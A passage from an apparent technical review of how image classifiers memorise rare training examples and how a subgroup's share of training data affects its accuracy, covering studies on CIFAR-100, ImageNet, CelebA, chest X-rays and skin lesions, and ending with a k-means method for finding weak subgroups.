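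The assumption that nothing carries over from other subgroups is less realistic. The networks Su and colleagues tested still recognised many kinds of object that were missing from their training data. The first image of a new kind of stove probably helps less than in Feldman's example, because the network has already learned something relevant from other stoves.

One image is also unlikely to be enough. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) helps explain why. It studies a problem in which each subgroup has some features with fixed values, while its other features are randomly 0 or 1. A learner with one example cannot tell which features are fixed. With two examples, half of the random features still agree by chance, and with five examples, one in sixteen do. Similarly, a network that has seen one photograph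 of a clay stove has no evidence from that subgroup about whether the clay or the blue wall behind it matters.

### Testing the theory on ImageNet and CIFAR-100

To estimate memorisation, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 for CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training images. For every image, they could then compare the networks trained on it with those trained without it. Measuring memorisation directly, by retraining a network many times without each image, would have required millions of training runs for a set of 50,000 images.

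About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for the same number of random images. The memorised images were therefore more useful than average, even though they included mislabelled and ambiguous ones. The difference is small, and on its own it is little evidence about rare subgroups.

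The more specific prediction is that a memorised image helps the network classify a few similar test images. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

| | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | MNIST (handwritten digits) |
|---|---|---|---|
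| Pairs found | 1,641 | 1,015 | 35 |
| Different test images in the pairs | 1,462 | 888 | 33 |
| Share of the test set | 2.92% | 8.88% | 0.33% |
| Test images that depended on only one training image | 1,298 | 774 | 31 |

The low numbers for MNIST fit the theory, because handwritten digits vary less than photographs and each digit has many examples. The images in most pairs looked alike.

Feldman and Zhang then removed the CIFAR-100 training images that appeared in pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000, and retrained the network 100 times. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. That drop accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, so the removed images had almost no measurable benefit for the rest of the test set.

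This is good evidence that individual training images can determine whether a network recognises an unusual test image, but weaker evidence about the kinds of subgroup in the medical and household audits. Feldman and Zhang did not label subgroups, so a pair could share a camera angle or a background instead of a type of object. Pairs with an influence above 40 points, which made up less than a fifth of the total, were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. The 15-point threshold also excludes subgroups with several training images, because removing any one image would make little difference.

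The memorisation seems to happen mainly in the layers that compute the embedding. When Feldman and Zhang kept the embeddings from a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only the last layer, just 38 images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The embedding had already placed the unusual images close to others of their class. Networks with several different architectures memorised similar sets of images.

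### Why low weight cannot explain every gap

If a network fits every training image, its loss is close to zero on rare and common subgroups alike, so each subgroup's weight in the average loss makes little difference. The network can still fail on new images of the rare subgroup, but the subgroup's low weight does not fully explain those failures.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) make this argument precise for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. When a boundary can separate the classes in the training data and nothing limits the size of the model's weights, training converges to the max-margin boundary, the one farthest from the closest training points. This happens even if developers make rare subgroups count more in the training loss.

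In Sohoni and colleagues' example, the max-margin boundary for very small α has weights in the ratio −1 to 4. Average-loss training would eventually find this boundary without subgroup labels if the limit on the weights were removed and the training set contained at least one point from each rare subgroup. The failure therefore depends on the weight limit as well as on the rare subgroups' share.

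Sagawa and colleagues also trained image classifiers of different widths to recognise blond hair in CelebA. They gave equal total weight to each of the four combinations of hair colour and gender, so each image from a rarer group counted more. The narrowest network could not fit all the training images, and its worst-group error was 12.4% in training and 25.6% on test images. The widest networks fitted every training image, but their worst-group test error was above 60%, with most errors on blond men. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models that fitted all the training images had at least 42.4%.

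Without the extra weight, worst-group error was high at every size. Low weight can therefore explain errors in the small networks, where correcting it helped, but not most of the errors in the large ones. The mathematical result assumes unlimited training time and no penalty on large network parameters, so extra weight can still help a large network that stops training early or has such a penalty. In earlier experiments by the same group, extra weight helped strongly regularised networks.

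### Shortcuts and memorised exceptions

Large networks could have learned the same general features as the small ones and memorised the images those features did not explain. Sagawa and colleagues propose that large networks do not do this because training favours solutions that memorise fewer images.

For example, suppose that 950 of the 1,000 stove images in a training set show an extractor hood and no images of other classes do. A network that recognises stoves by the hood must memorise the 50 images without one, whereas a network that uses the stove's shape must memorise every image in which the shape is unclear. If there are 100 of those, using the hood requires less memorisation. If 200 of the stove images had no hood, using the shape would require less. The number of exceptions can therefore affect what the network learns about the entire class.

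The mathematical version gives each training point a core feature, a spurious feature and a large number of random "noise" features. The noise differs from point to point, so the classifier can memorise a point by putting weight on its particular noise without affecting its predictions elsewhere. Each memorised point increases the total size of the weights. Sagawa and colleagues prove bounds of this form:

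- With the spurious feature alone: squared size of the weights ≤ a + b × number of exceptions
- With the core feature alone: squared size of the weights ≥ c × number of all training points

Here a, b and c are constants for a given level of noise. The max-margin boundary corresponds to the smallest weights that fit all the data with a fixed margin, which favors the spurious feature when exceptions are few. Worst-group error is at least two-thirds if the spurious feature is much clearer than the core feature and there are at least 100 exceptions, making up no more than about one in 2,000 training points. These conditions are extreme, so the theorem shows that the effect can happen but not how rare a subgroup must be in practice.

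Simulations produced the effect with less extreme numbers. With 3,000 points, 10% of them exceptions, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models levelled off at about 55%. Larger models did better on the worst group when there were equal numbers of exceptions and other points, and also when the researchers removed the information from the spurious features.

This last result cannot show that rarity is harmless without a spurious feature, because the simulated groups differed only in how that feature related to the label. Without it, the exceptions looked exactly like the rest of their class. Real subgroups, such as clay stoves, can look different in ways unrelated to a spurious feature.

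Discarding images provides stronger evidence about the real photographs. Sagawa and colleagues randomly removed images from the larger groups in CelebA until all four groups were the same size, which left only 3.4% of the training set. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with more than 60% for large networks trained on all the images with extra weight on the rare groups. Both training sets had the same number of blond men, so a shortage of photographs of them cannot explain most of the errors of the networks trained on the full set.

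A shortcut also may not look like a fault to a developer who checks only average accuracy. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between test loss and reliance on a spurious feature. Relying on the feature can improve performance when the test data have the same proportions as the training data.

### What each explanation predicts

The three models predict different effects from changes to a training set. The last column assumes a network that fits every training image.

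| Change | If low weight is the cause | If too few images are the cause | If a shortcut is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more images in the same proportions | Little effect | Fewer errors | Little effect |
| Copy the rare subgroup's images | Fewer errors | Little effect | Little effect |
| Discard images of common subgroups | Fewer errors | Little effect | Fewer errors |
| Collect new images of the rare subgroup | Fewer errors | Fewer errors | Fewer errors |

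All three explanations predict that new images of the rare subgroup will help, so an experiment that only adds such images can show that scarcity matters, but not why. On CelebA, giving the rare subgroup extra weight, which has the same effect on the loss as copying its images, failed in large networks, but discarding images succeeded. Only the last column matches both results.

### Pruning and privacy

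Feldman's theory also predicts that limiting memorisation will reduce accuracy most for subgroups with few images. Two common techniques limit memorisation. Pruning makes a network smaller by removing some of its connections, and differential privacy restricts how much any single training example can affect the trained model.

Feldman calculates how much accuracy is lost in three groups when no image can have a memorisation score above 0.5. The groups differ in their number of images or subgroups, but all have Zipf frequencies and ten possible labels. Under this limit, a classifier that would otherwise guess an image's label correctly 10% of the time can be right about that image at most 60% of the time.

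| Images of the group | Subgroups in it | Lowest achievable error | Extra error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 50,000 | 25,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If one training set combined the groups in the first two rows, the same limit would reduce accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group as for the larger one. The third row shows that a large group can lose almost as much accuracy if it is more varied.

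Experimental results match the direction of the prediction. According to Feldman, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) found that differential privacy reduced accuracy more for less well represented groups, and Hooker and colleagues (2020) found that compressing networks reduced accuracy unequally. In both cases, error increased most for atypical examples. The overall drop in accuracy under differential privacy also varies between data sets. In experiments by Papernot and colleagues, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST but from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

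Earlier observations that private networks do badly on atypical images helped inspire the theory, so the privacy results don't test it independently. The compression results came later and are more independent evidence. But the low weight of rare subgroups in training could also explain both findings. A pruned network has less capacity, so subgroups are more likely to conflict, and training on average loss then favours the common ones. Private training usually caps each image's influence, which limits the unusual images that would otherwise change the network most. To separate the explanations, researchers could prune networks after giving the rare subgroups more weight and check whether the unequal accuracy losses remain.

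Sagawa and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Feldman's, since their small networks, which could memorise less, did better on the rare groups. The two studies assume different things about what a network can learn from the rest of the class. Blond hair looks much the same on men and women, so a network that cannot memorise the blond men can still recognise their hair by learning from the women. In Feldman's model, the common subgroups contain no information about the rare ones, so a network has to memorise a rare image to learn anything about its subgroup. Limiting memorisation may therefore help a network recognise a collapsed lung without a drain, if the lung itself looks the same with or without one, but make it worse at recognising a clay stove that looks unlike any other stove.

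Privacy is hardest to reconcile with accuracy for the people in the smallest subgroups. Brown and colleagues prove that, in some problems, any training method with near-optimal accuracy must store almost all the information in many of its single examples, including irrelevant details, whereas Feldman's theorem concerns only the labels. Brown and colleagues assume that subgroups are independent, which they call a significant simplification for images, but they expect weaker results to hold without this assumption. In a medical data set, the stored examples would include the most unusual patient scans.

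### Rare images and wrong labels

A high memorisation score does not prove that an image belongs to a rare subgroup. A photograph of a chair labelled "stove" would also get a high score, because a network would predict "stove" only after seeing that photograph in training. In a 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues object that research on memorisation often fails to separate these cases. They distinguish rare classes, atypical but valid images within a class, and noise, which includes wrong labels. They argue that methods that suppress the memorisation of noise can also discard the atypical images that a network needs to treat groups fairly.

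The objection limits what we can conclude from Feldman and Zhang's finding that 32% of ImageNet images had high scores, since an unknown part of that figure is noise. It affects their results on pairs less, because memorising a chair labelled "stove" would not normally help a network recognise a real stove in the test set. It could help if the test set contained a near-duplicate with the same wrong label, but most pairs were not near-duplicates.

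Feldman's theory partly accounts for wrong labels. A classifier still does best to fit the recorded label of a single image if that label is more likely to be correct than any other, even though some such labels will be wrong. The benefit shrinks as the labels become less reliable. This argument works for occasional mistakes, but not for labels as unreliable as those for degenerative joint disease in the MURA limb X-rays.

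Li and colleagues describe several ways to separate rare images from noise. One, from Carlini and colleagues, combines three measurements: how much small, deliberately misleading changes to the images reduce accuracy, how much different networks disagree about an image, and how much differential privacy reduces accuracy. On this account, the misleading changes have little effect on valid rare images, and different networks disagree little about them. Another method counts how often a network gets an image wrong during a single training run. This count correlates at 0.85 with a measure that requires many runs, so it can find difficult images with less compute. However, difficulty alone does not distinguish a correctly labelled clay stove from a mislabelled chair.

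When a subgroup has many correctly labelled images, a network can often use them to infer the right label for a mislabelled one, so it doesn't need to memorise the mistake. That comparison isn't possible if the subgroup has only one image. Scarcity therefore makes memorisation useful but also makes wrong labels harder to detect, and a mistake can affect predictions for the whole subgroup, as in Weiss's diagram.

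## How does a subgroup's accuracy change with its share of the training images?

Accuracy on a subgroup usually rises with its share of the training images, but the effect ranges from tens of percentage points to almost nothing. In one experiment, removing three-quarters of the training photographs of dolphins lowered accuracy on dolphins by 14 points. In another, varying the balance of men and women in a set of chest X-rays changed accuracy on either sex by less than half a point on average. The researchers chose the training images themselves, so these experiments are better evidence of cause than audits of finished classifiers. Accuracy on a subgroup seems to depend most on having images of that subgroup when the network represents it differently from the rest of its class.

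### Removing images from CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 has 20 broad classes, each divided into five labelled subgroups with 500 training images and 100 test images per subgroup. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on the class labels alone and measured its accuracy on each subgroup. They then picked two subgroups at random, dolphins and mountains, and trained again with 75% of their images removed. In a separate experiment, they kept all the images but gave a quarter of each subgroup's images a random wrong class label.

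| | Original data | 75% of the subgroup removed | 25% of the subgroup mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Their class (marine mammals) | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Mountains | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Their class (outdoor scenes) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Most of the accuracy loss came from the shortage of images in the subgroup itself. The removal also shrank each class by 15%, but this had little effect. Dolphins are a fifth of their class, so their 14-point loss accounts for 2.8 of the 4 points that the class lost, and the other four subgroups lost only about 1.5 points on average. The same calculation for mountains gives the same figure.

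The exact sizes of the drops are uncertain. Each subgroup has 100 test images, so one image changes its accuracy by one percentage point, and the margin of error on a difference between two networks could be as large as 12 points. Two subgroups out of 100 are also a small sample.

Wrong labels lowered accuracy on mountains almost as much as missing images did. The mislabelled set still had 375 correctly labelled mountains, three times as many as the reduced set, yet accuracy was only 2 points higher. Wrong labels lowered accuracy much less for dolphins. A count of images can therefore overstate how much a network can learn from a subgroup, as it probably does for degenerative joint disease in the MURA X-rays.

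Accuracy also varied among subgroups with equal numbers of training images. In the original data, where every subgroup had 500, accuracy on the worst subgroup of a class could be more than 30 points below accuracy on the class, a larger gap than removing three-quarters of the images created. To check for chance, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues shuffled the subgroup labels within each class to create random subgroups of the same size. The variance in accuracy among the random subgroups was 66% lower on average, so chance explains roughly a third of the original variance and real differences between the subgroups explain the rest. Some subgroups may be inherently harder to classify, and 500 images may cover a uniform subgroup better than a varied one.

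### A scaling law for subgroups

A subgroup can also benefit from images of other subgroups. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed an equation that separates the two contributions:

error on the subgroup ≈ σ² / n₁ᵖ + τ² / nᑫ + δ

Here n₁ is the number of training images from the subgroup and n is the total number from all subgroups. The constants σ and p describe how much the subgroup's own images matter and how quickly their benefit diminishes, and τ and q describe the same things for the total number of images. The last term, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If developers trained a separate classifier for each subgroup, images from other subgroups could not help, so τ would be zero. If the subgroups did not differ in any way that mattered to the task, σ would be zero.

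Rolf and colleagues use a simple linear regression to show where the two terms come from. Two subgroups share all the coefficients except a constant. Only a subgroup's own data can determine its constant, which adds an error proportional to 1/n₁. Data from both subgroups help to estimate the shared coefficients, so the error from those is proportional to 1/n.

Their clearest example with images uses birds, planes, horses and cars from CIFAR-10, a collection similar to CIFAR-100. The network had to decide whether the object moves by air or by land, so each class contained one kind of animal and one kind of vehicle. The researchers varied the proportion of animals in a training set of 10,000 images, and in further runs they varied the total as well. For animals, the fitted values were σ = 1.9, p = 0.47 and δ = 0.001, with τ close to zero. For vehicles, they were σ = 1.6, p = 0.54 and δ = 0.001,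 again with τ close to zero. These values imply the following error rates:

| Training images of the subgroup | Error on animals | Error on vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 6% |
| 5,000 | 7% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 2% |

Increasing the number of animal images from 500 to 1,000 lowers the error on animals by about 6 points, while increasing it from 5,000 to 10,000 lowers it by only about 2. The error on animals is also more than twice the error on vehicles at every image count, so training on equal numbers of each would not close the gap.

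With an exponent near 0.5, losing three-quarters of a subgroup's images should roughly double its error. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the error rose by a factor of 1.6 for dolphins (from 22% to 36%) and 2.9 for mountains (from 10% to 29%). The law therefore predicts the right order of magnitude on a different task, but not the precise error.

If the subgroups have the same σ and p, the law also implies that the training set with the lowest overall error gives small subgroups a larger share than they have in the population, because an additional image reduces error more for a small subgroup than for a large one. The best share for a subgroup is proportional to its share of the population raised to the power 1/(p + 1). With p = 0.5, a subgroup that makes up 10% of the population should get about 19% of the training images. Real subgroups had different values of σ and p, so this result is a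 guide to the direction of the adjustment rather than its size.

In the experiments, overall error changed little over a wide range of subgroup proportions. For the animals and vehicles, it rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. Between those limits, the error on each subgroup still varied considerably, so a developer could improve accuracy on the weaker subgroup without raising overall error much.

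Rolf and colleagues fitted the law only to subgroups with at least 500 images in the animal and vehicle data, and at least 200 in a set of skin lesions, so it does not cover the many rare subgroups that have only dozens of images. The estimates are also unstable. The value of τ for animals was almost zero, but its standard deviation was about 1.8 million, so the fit cannot show that images of vehicles were useless for recognising animals. The researchers also used ten different pilot samples to calculate the best share for one genre in a set of 40,000 book reviews, and the answers ranged from almost 0% to 82%.

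The equation also assumes that adding images never hurts performance. Rolf and colleagues found a counterexample in the International Skin Imaging Collaboration's skin-lesion images, which come from several studies. One study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of them benign. Leaving SONIC out of the training set raised the AUC on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905. SONIC appears to be the source of the coloured patches that make many benign images in this collection easy to classify. If so, the SONIC images may have taught the network a shortcut that did not work on images from the other studies.

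### Subgroups absent from training

When a subgroup has no training images, a network has to recognise it from its resemblance to other subgroups. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, created four tests of this by grouping ImageNet's categories into broader classes. They randomly assigned half of the categories in each class to training and kept the other half for testing. In one test, the class "dog" contained bloodhounds and Pekinese in the training images, and Great Pyrenees and papillons in the test images.

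The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard network design.

| Test | Kinds per class in training | Familiar kinds | Missing kinds | Missing kinds, last layer retrained on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 classes of any type | 10 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| 30 classes of any type | 4 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| 17 classes of living things | 2 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| 26 classes of objects | 2 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

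The networks' accuracy was 29 to 46 percentage points lower on kinds missing from the training images than on familiar kinds. Human annotators saw example images from two unnamed classes and sorted new images into one or the other. Their accuracy was only slightly lower on the missing kinds, and in two of the four tests the drop was within the margin of error. On the same two-way choice, the best network was more accurate than the annotators on familiar kinds but less accurate on missing ones. The missing kinds therefore shared enough features with the familiar ones for people to recognise them, but the network had not learned all of those features.

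Retraining only the last layer on images of the missing kinds recovered 58% to 81% of the lost accuracy. The embeddings already contained much of the information needed to classify these images, although the network had never trained on those kinds. The remaining loss seems to come from the embeddings themselves, because networks trained on the missing kinds from the start did better. The retraining used all the training images of these kinds, so it doesn't show how few would have been enough. Santurkar and colleagues also chose the learning rate using test accuracy, so the reported recovery is slightly higher than it would be in practice.

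They then changed which kinds were missing. Accuracy fell less when the missing kinds were close relatives of those in training than when they were distant relatives. Training included no images of the missing kinds in either case, so the effect of having no images depends on what else is in the class.

### Men and women in medical images

Experiments on patients' sex have given less consistent results. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise 14 conditions in chest X-rays from CXR14. They varied the proportion of women from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points while keeping the total constant, and gave both sexes the same number of images of each condition. Over 20 random splits, networks trained on one sex did consistently worse on the other. The average AUC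 for the minority sex was significantly lower even when that sex made up 25% of the training set.

However, a network trained on a balanced set performed about as well on each sex as one trained only on that sex. Replacing the X-rays of men with more X-rays of women did not significantly improve performance on women, so X-rays of men were good substitutes once the network had seen enough women. The diminishing returns in Rolf and colleagues' equation would produce a similar pattern.

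Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with stricter sampling in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*. Some patients in CXR14 have as many as 184 X-rays, so a few people can dominate a training set. They used only one image per patient, choosing one that showed the disease where possible because "no finding" labels are often wrong. They trained on sets in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the patients were women, and compared six conditions in CXR14 and CheXpert.

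In most cases, the sex with more training images did not always have the higher AUC, so scarcity cannot be the only cause of the gap. For pneumothorax, the networks did better on men in CXR14, even when trained only on women, but better on women in CheXpert. Weng and colleagues also found that the proportion of women in the training set affected AUC, strongly for some diseases. Their results therefore do not contradict those of Larrazabal and colleagues, since accuracy on women can rise with their share of the training images and still remain below accuracy on men.

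The persistent gap has some other cause. Cropping off the lower two-fifths of every image, to test the proposal that breast tissue obscures the lungs, did not close it. Weng and colleagues also trained networks on one collection and tested them on the other. For pneumothorax, large gaps between men and women appeared only on CXR14 test images, whichever collection the network had trained on. This fits a cause in the test images, such as wrong labels or an uneven distribution of chest drains, better than a shortage of women in the training images. *Slicing Through Bias* reports worse performance in both collections on patients with pneumothorax but no drain and on patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, so the gap could arise partly because men and women have drains at different rates.

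Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues found a smaller effect in *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches* (2022), which tested 11 different proportions of men and women among COVID-19 patients. Sex affected COVID-19 detection only slightly, and age had a small but more consistent effect. But all the COVID-19 images came from one hospital group and all the other images came from a separate collection. A network could have told the two classes apart by differences in equipment or image processing, which would have worked equally well for men and women. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the balance of patients is unimportant.

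Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, studied a different task, outlining organs in abdominal CT scans. They trained networks on scans of only men or only women, using equal numbers of each, and measured how well the networks' outlines overlapped with ones drawn by a person. In one collection, overlap for men's kidneys was about 6% lower after training on women than after training on men. In another, overlap for women's left kidneys was 1.25% higher after training on men than after training on women.

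Čevora and colleagues suggest that the scans of men were more varied. In the first collection, the standard deviation of kidney volume was 80 ml among the men and 69 ml among the women. A varied set of men's scans could cover the range of women's kidneys better than a uniform set of women's scans does. The women's share of the images would then be a poor measure of how well the training set covers them. The evidence for this is limited. The researchers made 64 comparisons by age and sex, of which about three would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Outlining an organ also differs from classifying an image, so the result may not apply to classifiers.

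### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tried to predict which subgroups would benefit from a larger share of the training images. They trained a network on a random part of a data set and then fine-tuned it on 11 mixtures of two subgroups, from 0% to 100% of each in steps of 10 points, keeping the total number of images the same. They repeated this for many ways of dividing the images, such as by the patient's sex or the type of scanner, and fitted a straight line to each subgroup's accuracy against its share. A slope of 0.1 means that accuracy rises by 10 points as the subgroup's share goes from 0% to 100%.

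The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. The table gives averages over the two subgroups, in percentage points of balanced accuracy. The networks had to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in the X-rays and malignancy in the skin images.

| Images | Division into subgroups | Whole network fine-tuned | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | Front or side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
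| | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| | Age | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| | Sex | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| | White or non-white | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | Source of the images | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| | Location on the body | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| | Sex | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| | Age | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| | Random division | −1.0 | −0.1 |

A random division should have no effect, so its figure of −1.0 roughly indicates the noise in the skin-lesion results. Most of the X-ray effects are no larger than that, but the X-ray data set was larger and gave more precise estimates. Sex had almost no effect in X-rays but a clear one in skin lesions, so whether a property matters depends on the task and the data.

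#### Three explanations that were not reliable

Alloula and colleagues checked whether subgroups gained more from a larger share if they had been rare in the initial training data, had started with low accuracy, or had very unequal numbers of positive and negative cases. None of these factors predicted the gains in every data set. X-rays showing support devices, for example, were rare initially but gained little from a larger share.

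This does not refute the three explanations. Low initial accuracy correlated significantly with the effect of allocation in the X-rays (0.52) and in a collection of online comments (0.93). Unequal numbers of positive and negative cases also correlated significantly with it in the comments. The skin lesions were the only dataset where none of the three correlated significantly, but that comparison had just ten subgroups, too few to detect a moderate correlation. Rarity had no significant correlation in any dataset, though it came close in the comments (0.59, p = 0.053).

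#### What the hypothesis predicts

Their own explanation, the latent separation hypothesis, is that a subgroup's share affects its accuracy when the network embeds that subgroup's images differently from those of the other subgroup in the same class. A boundary learned from one subgroup also works for the other if their embeddings overlap, but if the embeddings are separate, the network needs examples from both to place the boundary correctly.

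They illustrate this with handwritten digits that a network had to classify as odd or even. Half the digits were red and half green, which had no bearing on the answer, and the embeddings of the two colours overlapped. The embeddings of digits below 5 and digits from 5 upwards were more distinct, since the network has to recognise a 3 and a 7 separately to know that both are odd. As predicted, accuracy on a colour hardly depended on its share of the training images, but accuracy on the low or high digits fell sharply as their share shrank. The colour groups and the low and high groups had the same number of images, initial accuracy and proportions of odd and even digits, so none of the three usual explanations can account for the difference.

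#### The theorem

The researchers measure separation by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose that, within each of two classes, the embeddings of the two subgroups are at most ε apart. For any two classifiers that use these embeddings, the theorem states that

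change in accuracy on a subgroup ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

Accuracy here means balanced accuracy. The proof uses the fact that a classifier assigns one region of the embedding space to each class, so recall on a subgroup is the probability that its embeddings fall in the region for its class. If a subgroup's embeddings are distributed almost like those of its whole class, this probability differs from recall on the class by at most ε. This holds for both classifiers, which adds 2ε to the bound, and the remaining term is the difference between their overall accuracies.

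For example, if ε is 0.05 and overall accuracy changes by 1 point, accuracy on the subgroup can change by at most 11 points. If ε is 0.5 or more, the theorem sets no limit on the change. It therefore proves that a subgroup with little separation is insensitive to its share, but not that a well-separated subgroup is sensitive.

The theorem assumes that the embeddings stay fixed, as they do when developers retrain only the last layer. In their experiments, Alloula and colleagues approximated the theorem's distance between subgroups by comparing them on each number in the embedding separately and averaging the results. This average can be smaller than the true distance, because two subgroups can match on every number taken alone and still differ in how the numbers combine. The limits they calculated from it are therefore estimates and are not guaranteed to hold.

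#### Evidence for the hypothesis

The main evidence is a correlation between separation and sensitivity across the subgroups in each real data set. The correlation also appeared when the researchers fine-tuned whole networks or trained them from scratch, with coefficients from 0.33 to 0.93. It appeared again in CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, two large networks each trained on more than a million medical images. Balancing the fine-tuning images by view or type of scanner raised subgroup accuracy by about 2 to 3 points, while balancing them by sex or race had little effect.

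A correlation could arise because a third property makes subgroups both distinct and sensitive to their share of the training images. Scanner type may be one such property. Effusion was present in 35% of X-rays from portable scanners but 11% of those from fixed ones, so changing the mix of scanners also changed how common effusion was.

To test for a causal link, Alloula and colleagues trained an X-ray network with a penalty for separating the subgroups. Separation fell by 13%, and the average effect of allocation on accuracy fell from 1 point to zero. But the penalty also reduced overall accuracy from 79.4% to 73.7%, possibly because the network lost features it needed for the diagnosis. The effect of allocation was also only 1 point to begin with, so it could not fall much. The researchers rightly call this evidence preliminary.

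### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the networks' earlier training. In Alloula and colleagues' main experiments, a subgroup with a 0% allocation had still appeared in the initial training, which for X-rays used about 33,000 images with roughly equal numbers of men and women. These experiments therefore measured the value of further images, whereas the networks in BREEDS had trained on none of the missing kinds. When Alloula and colleagues trained from scratch, allocation affected the loss about ten times as much as when they retrained only the last layer.

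Fixing the total number of training images also makes the effect look smaller, because every image added to one subgroup replaces an image of another. Suppose that 100 more X-rays of women would raise accuracy on women by 1 point, and 100 more of men would raise accuracy on women by 0.9 points. Replacing 100 X-rays of men with 100 of women would then raise it by only 0.1 points, although removing 100 X-rays of women without replacing them would lower it by a full point. A slope of zero can therefore mean that the two kinds of image are equally useful rather than useless.

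The smaller training set can't explain why accuracy dropped so much in the CIFAR-100 experiment. Removing 375 dolphin images without replacing them shrank the set of 50,000 by less than 1%, and the network still had 2,000 images of other marine mammals. Those images were poor substitutes for images of dolphins, whereas X-rays of men seem to be good substitutes for X-rays of women in many diagnoses.

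Alloula and colleagues found that the loss changed about twice as fast, on average, in the first and last tenths of the range of shares as it did over the whole range. A subgroup that makes up 2% of its class lies in the first tenth, so the average slope from 0% to 100% probably understates how much it would gain from more images. None of the experiments on men and women tested a share between 0% and 10%, except possibly the COVID-19 study, which used 11 proportions.

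A subgroup's distinctness from the rest of its class explains more of the results than any of these differences in design. Within BREEDS, the networks, the training method and the number of missing images stayed the same, but accuracy still fell further for subgroups distantly related to those in the training set than for closely related ones. The coloured digits show the same contrast within one experiment. If so, a classifier should need training images of clay hearths more than images of an unfamiliar brand of gas burner, even if both are equally rare.

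The separation is hardest to measure for small subgroups, where measuring it would be most useful, because estimates of total variation distance tend to be too high when there are few images. In the skin-lesion data, which had 1,000 test images and as few as 60 in the smallest subgroup, even random divisions had an estimated distance above 0.25. A developer with 40 photographs of charcoal stoves would therefore find some separation whether or not the network treated them differently. The developer would have to compare it with the separation for 40 stove photographs picked at random.

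## How can weak subgroups be found when nobody has labelled them?

Developers can label more subgroups before testing, look for patterns in a classifier's errors, or use software that searches for groups of images with many errors. Such software can find real failures, but in tests on photographs with known weak subgroups, it missed about half or more of them and had the most trouble with rare ones. Many of the weak subgroups it finds are not rare, so finding one does not explain why the classifier makes errors on it.

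### Labelling more subgroups and reviewing errors

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited hip fractures and limb X-rays using what they call schema completion, which means writing a fuller list of subgroups in advance and labelling the test images with them. A professional body could standardise the list so that developers all report results for the same subgroups. But the list includes only subgroups that someone thought to add, and labelling all of them may take too long. It also goes out of date, since a list written before hospitals adopt a new implant will not include patients who have one.

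In error auditing, a reviewer looks for a property that is more common among the classifier's errors than among its correct predictions. A radiologist discovered the undrained collapsed lungs this way. The reviewer doesn't need a list of subgroups but has to notice the pattern, which is hard when the subgroup is rare. If 10 of a class's 1,000 test images form a subgroup, and the classifier misses half of them and 5% of the rest, the reviewer will see about 55 errors, only five of them from the subgroup.

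### Searching with k-means

Software can sort the images before anyone looks at them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version of such a search, using a standard clustering method called k-means:

1. Take the test images of one class and the classifier's embedding of each.
2. Divide them into k clusters. K-means assigns each image to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the mean of its images, and repeats. The researchers did this with two, three, four and five clusters.
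3. For each k, consider only clusters with more than 100 images, and pick the two whose error rates differ most.
4. Of the resulting pairs, keep the one whose centres are farthest apart.

A person then compares the high-error cluster with the low-error one. To check whether this comparison would have revealed the subgroups they already knew about, the researchers calculated how common each subgroup was in the two clusters.

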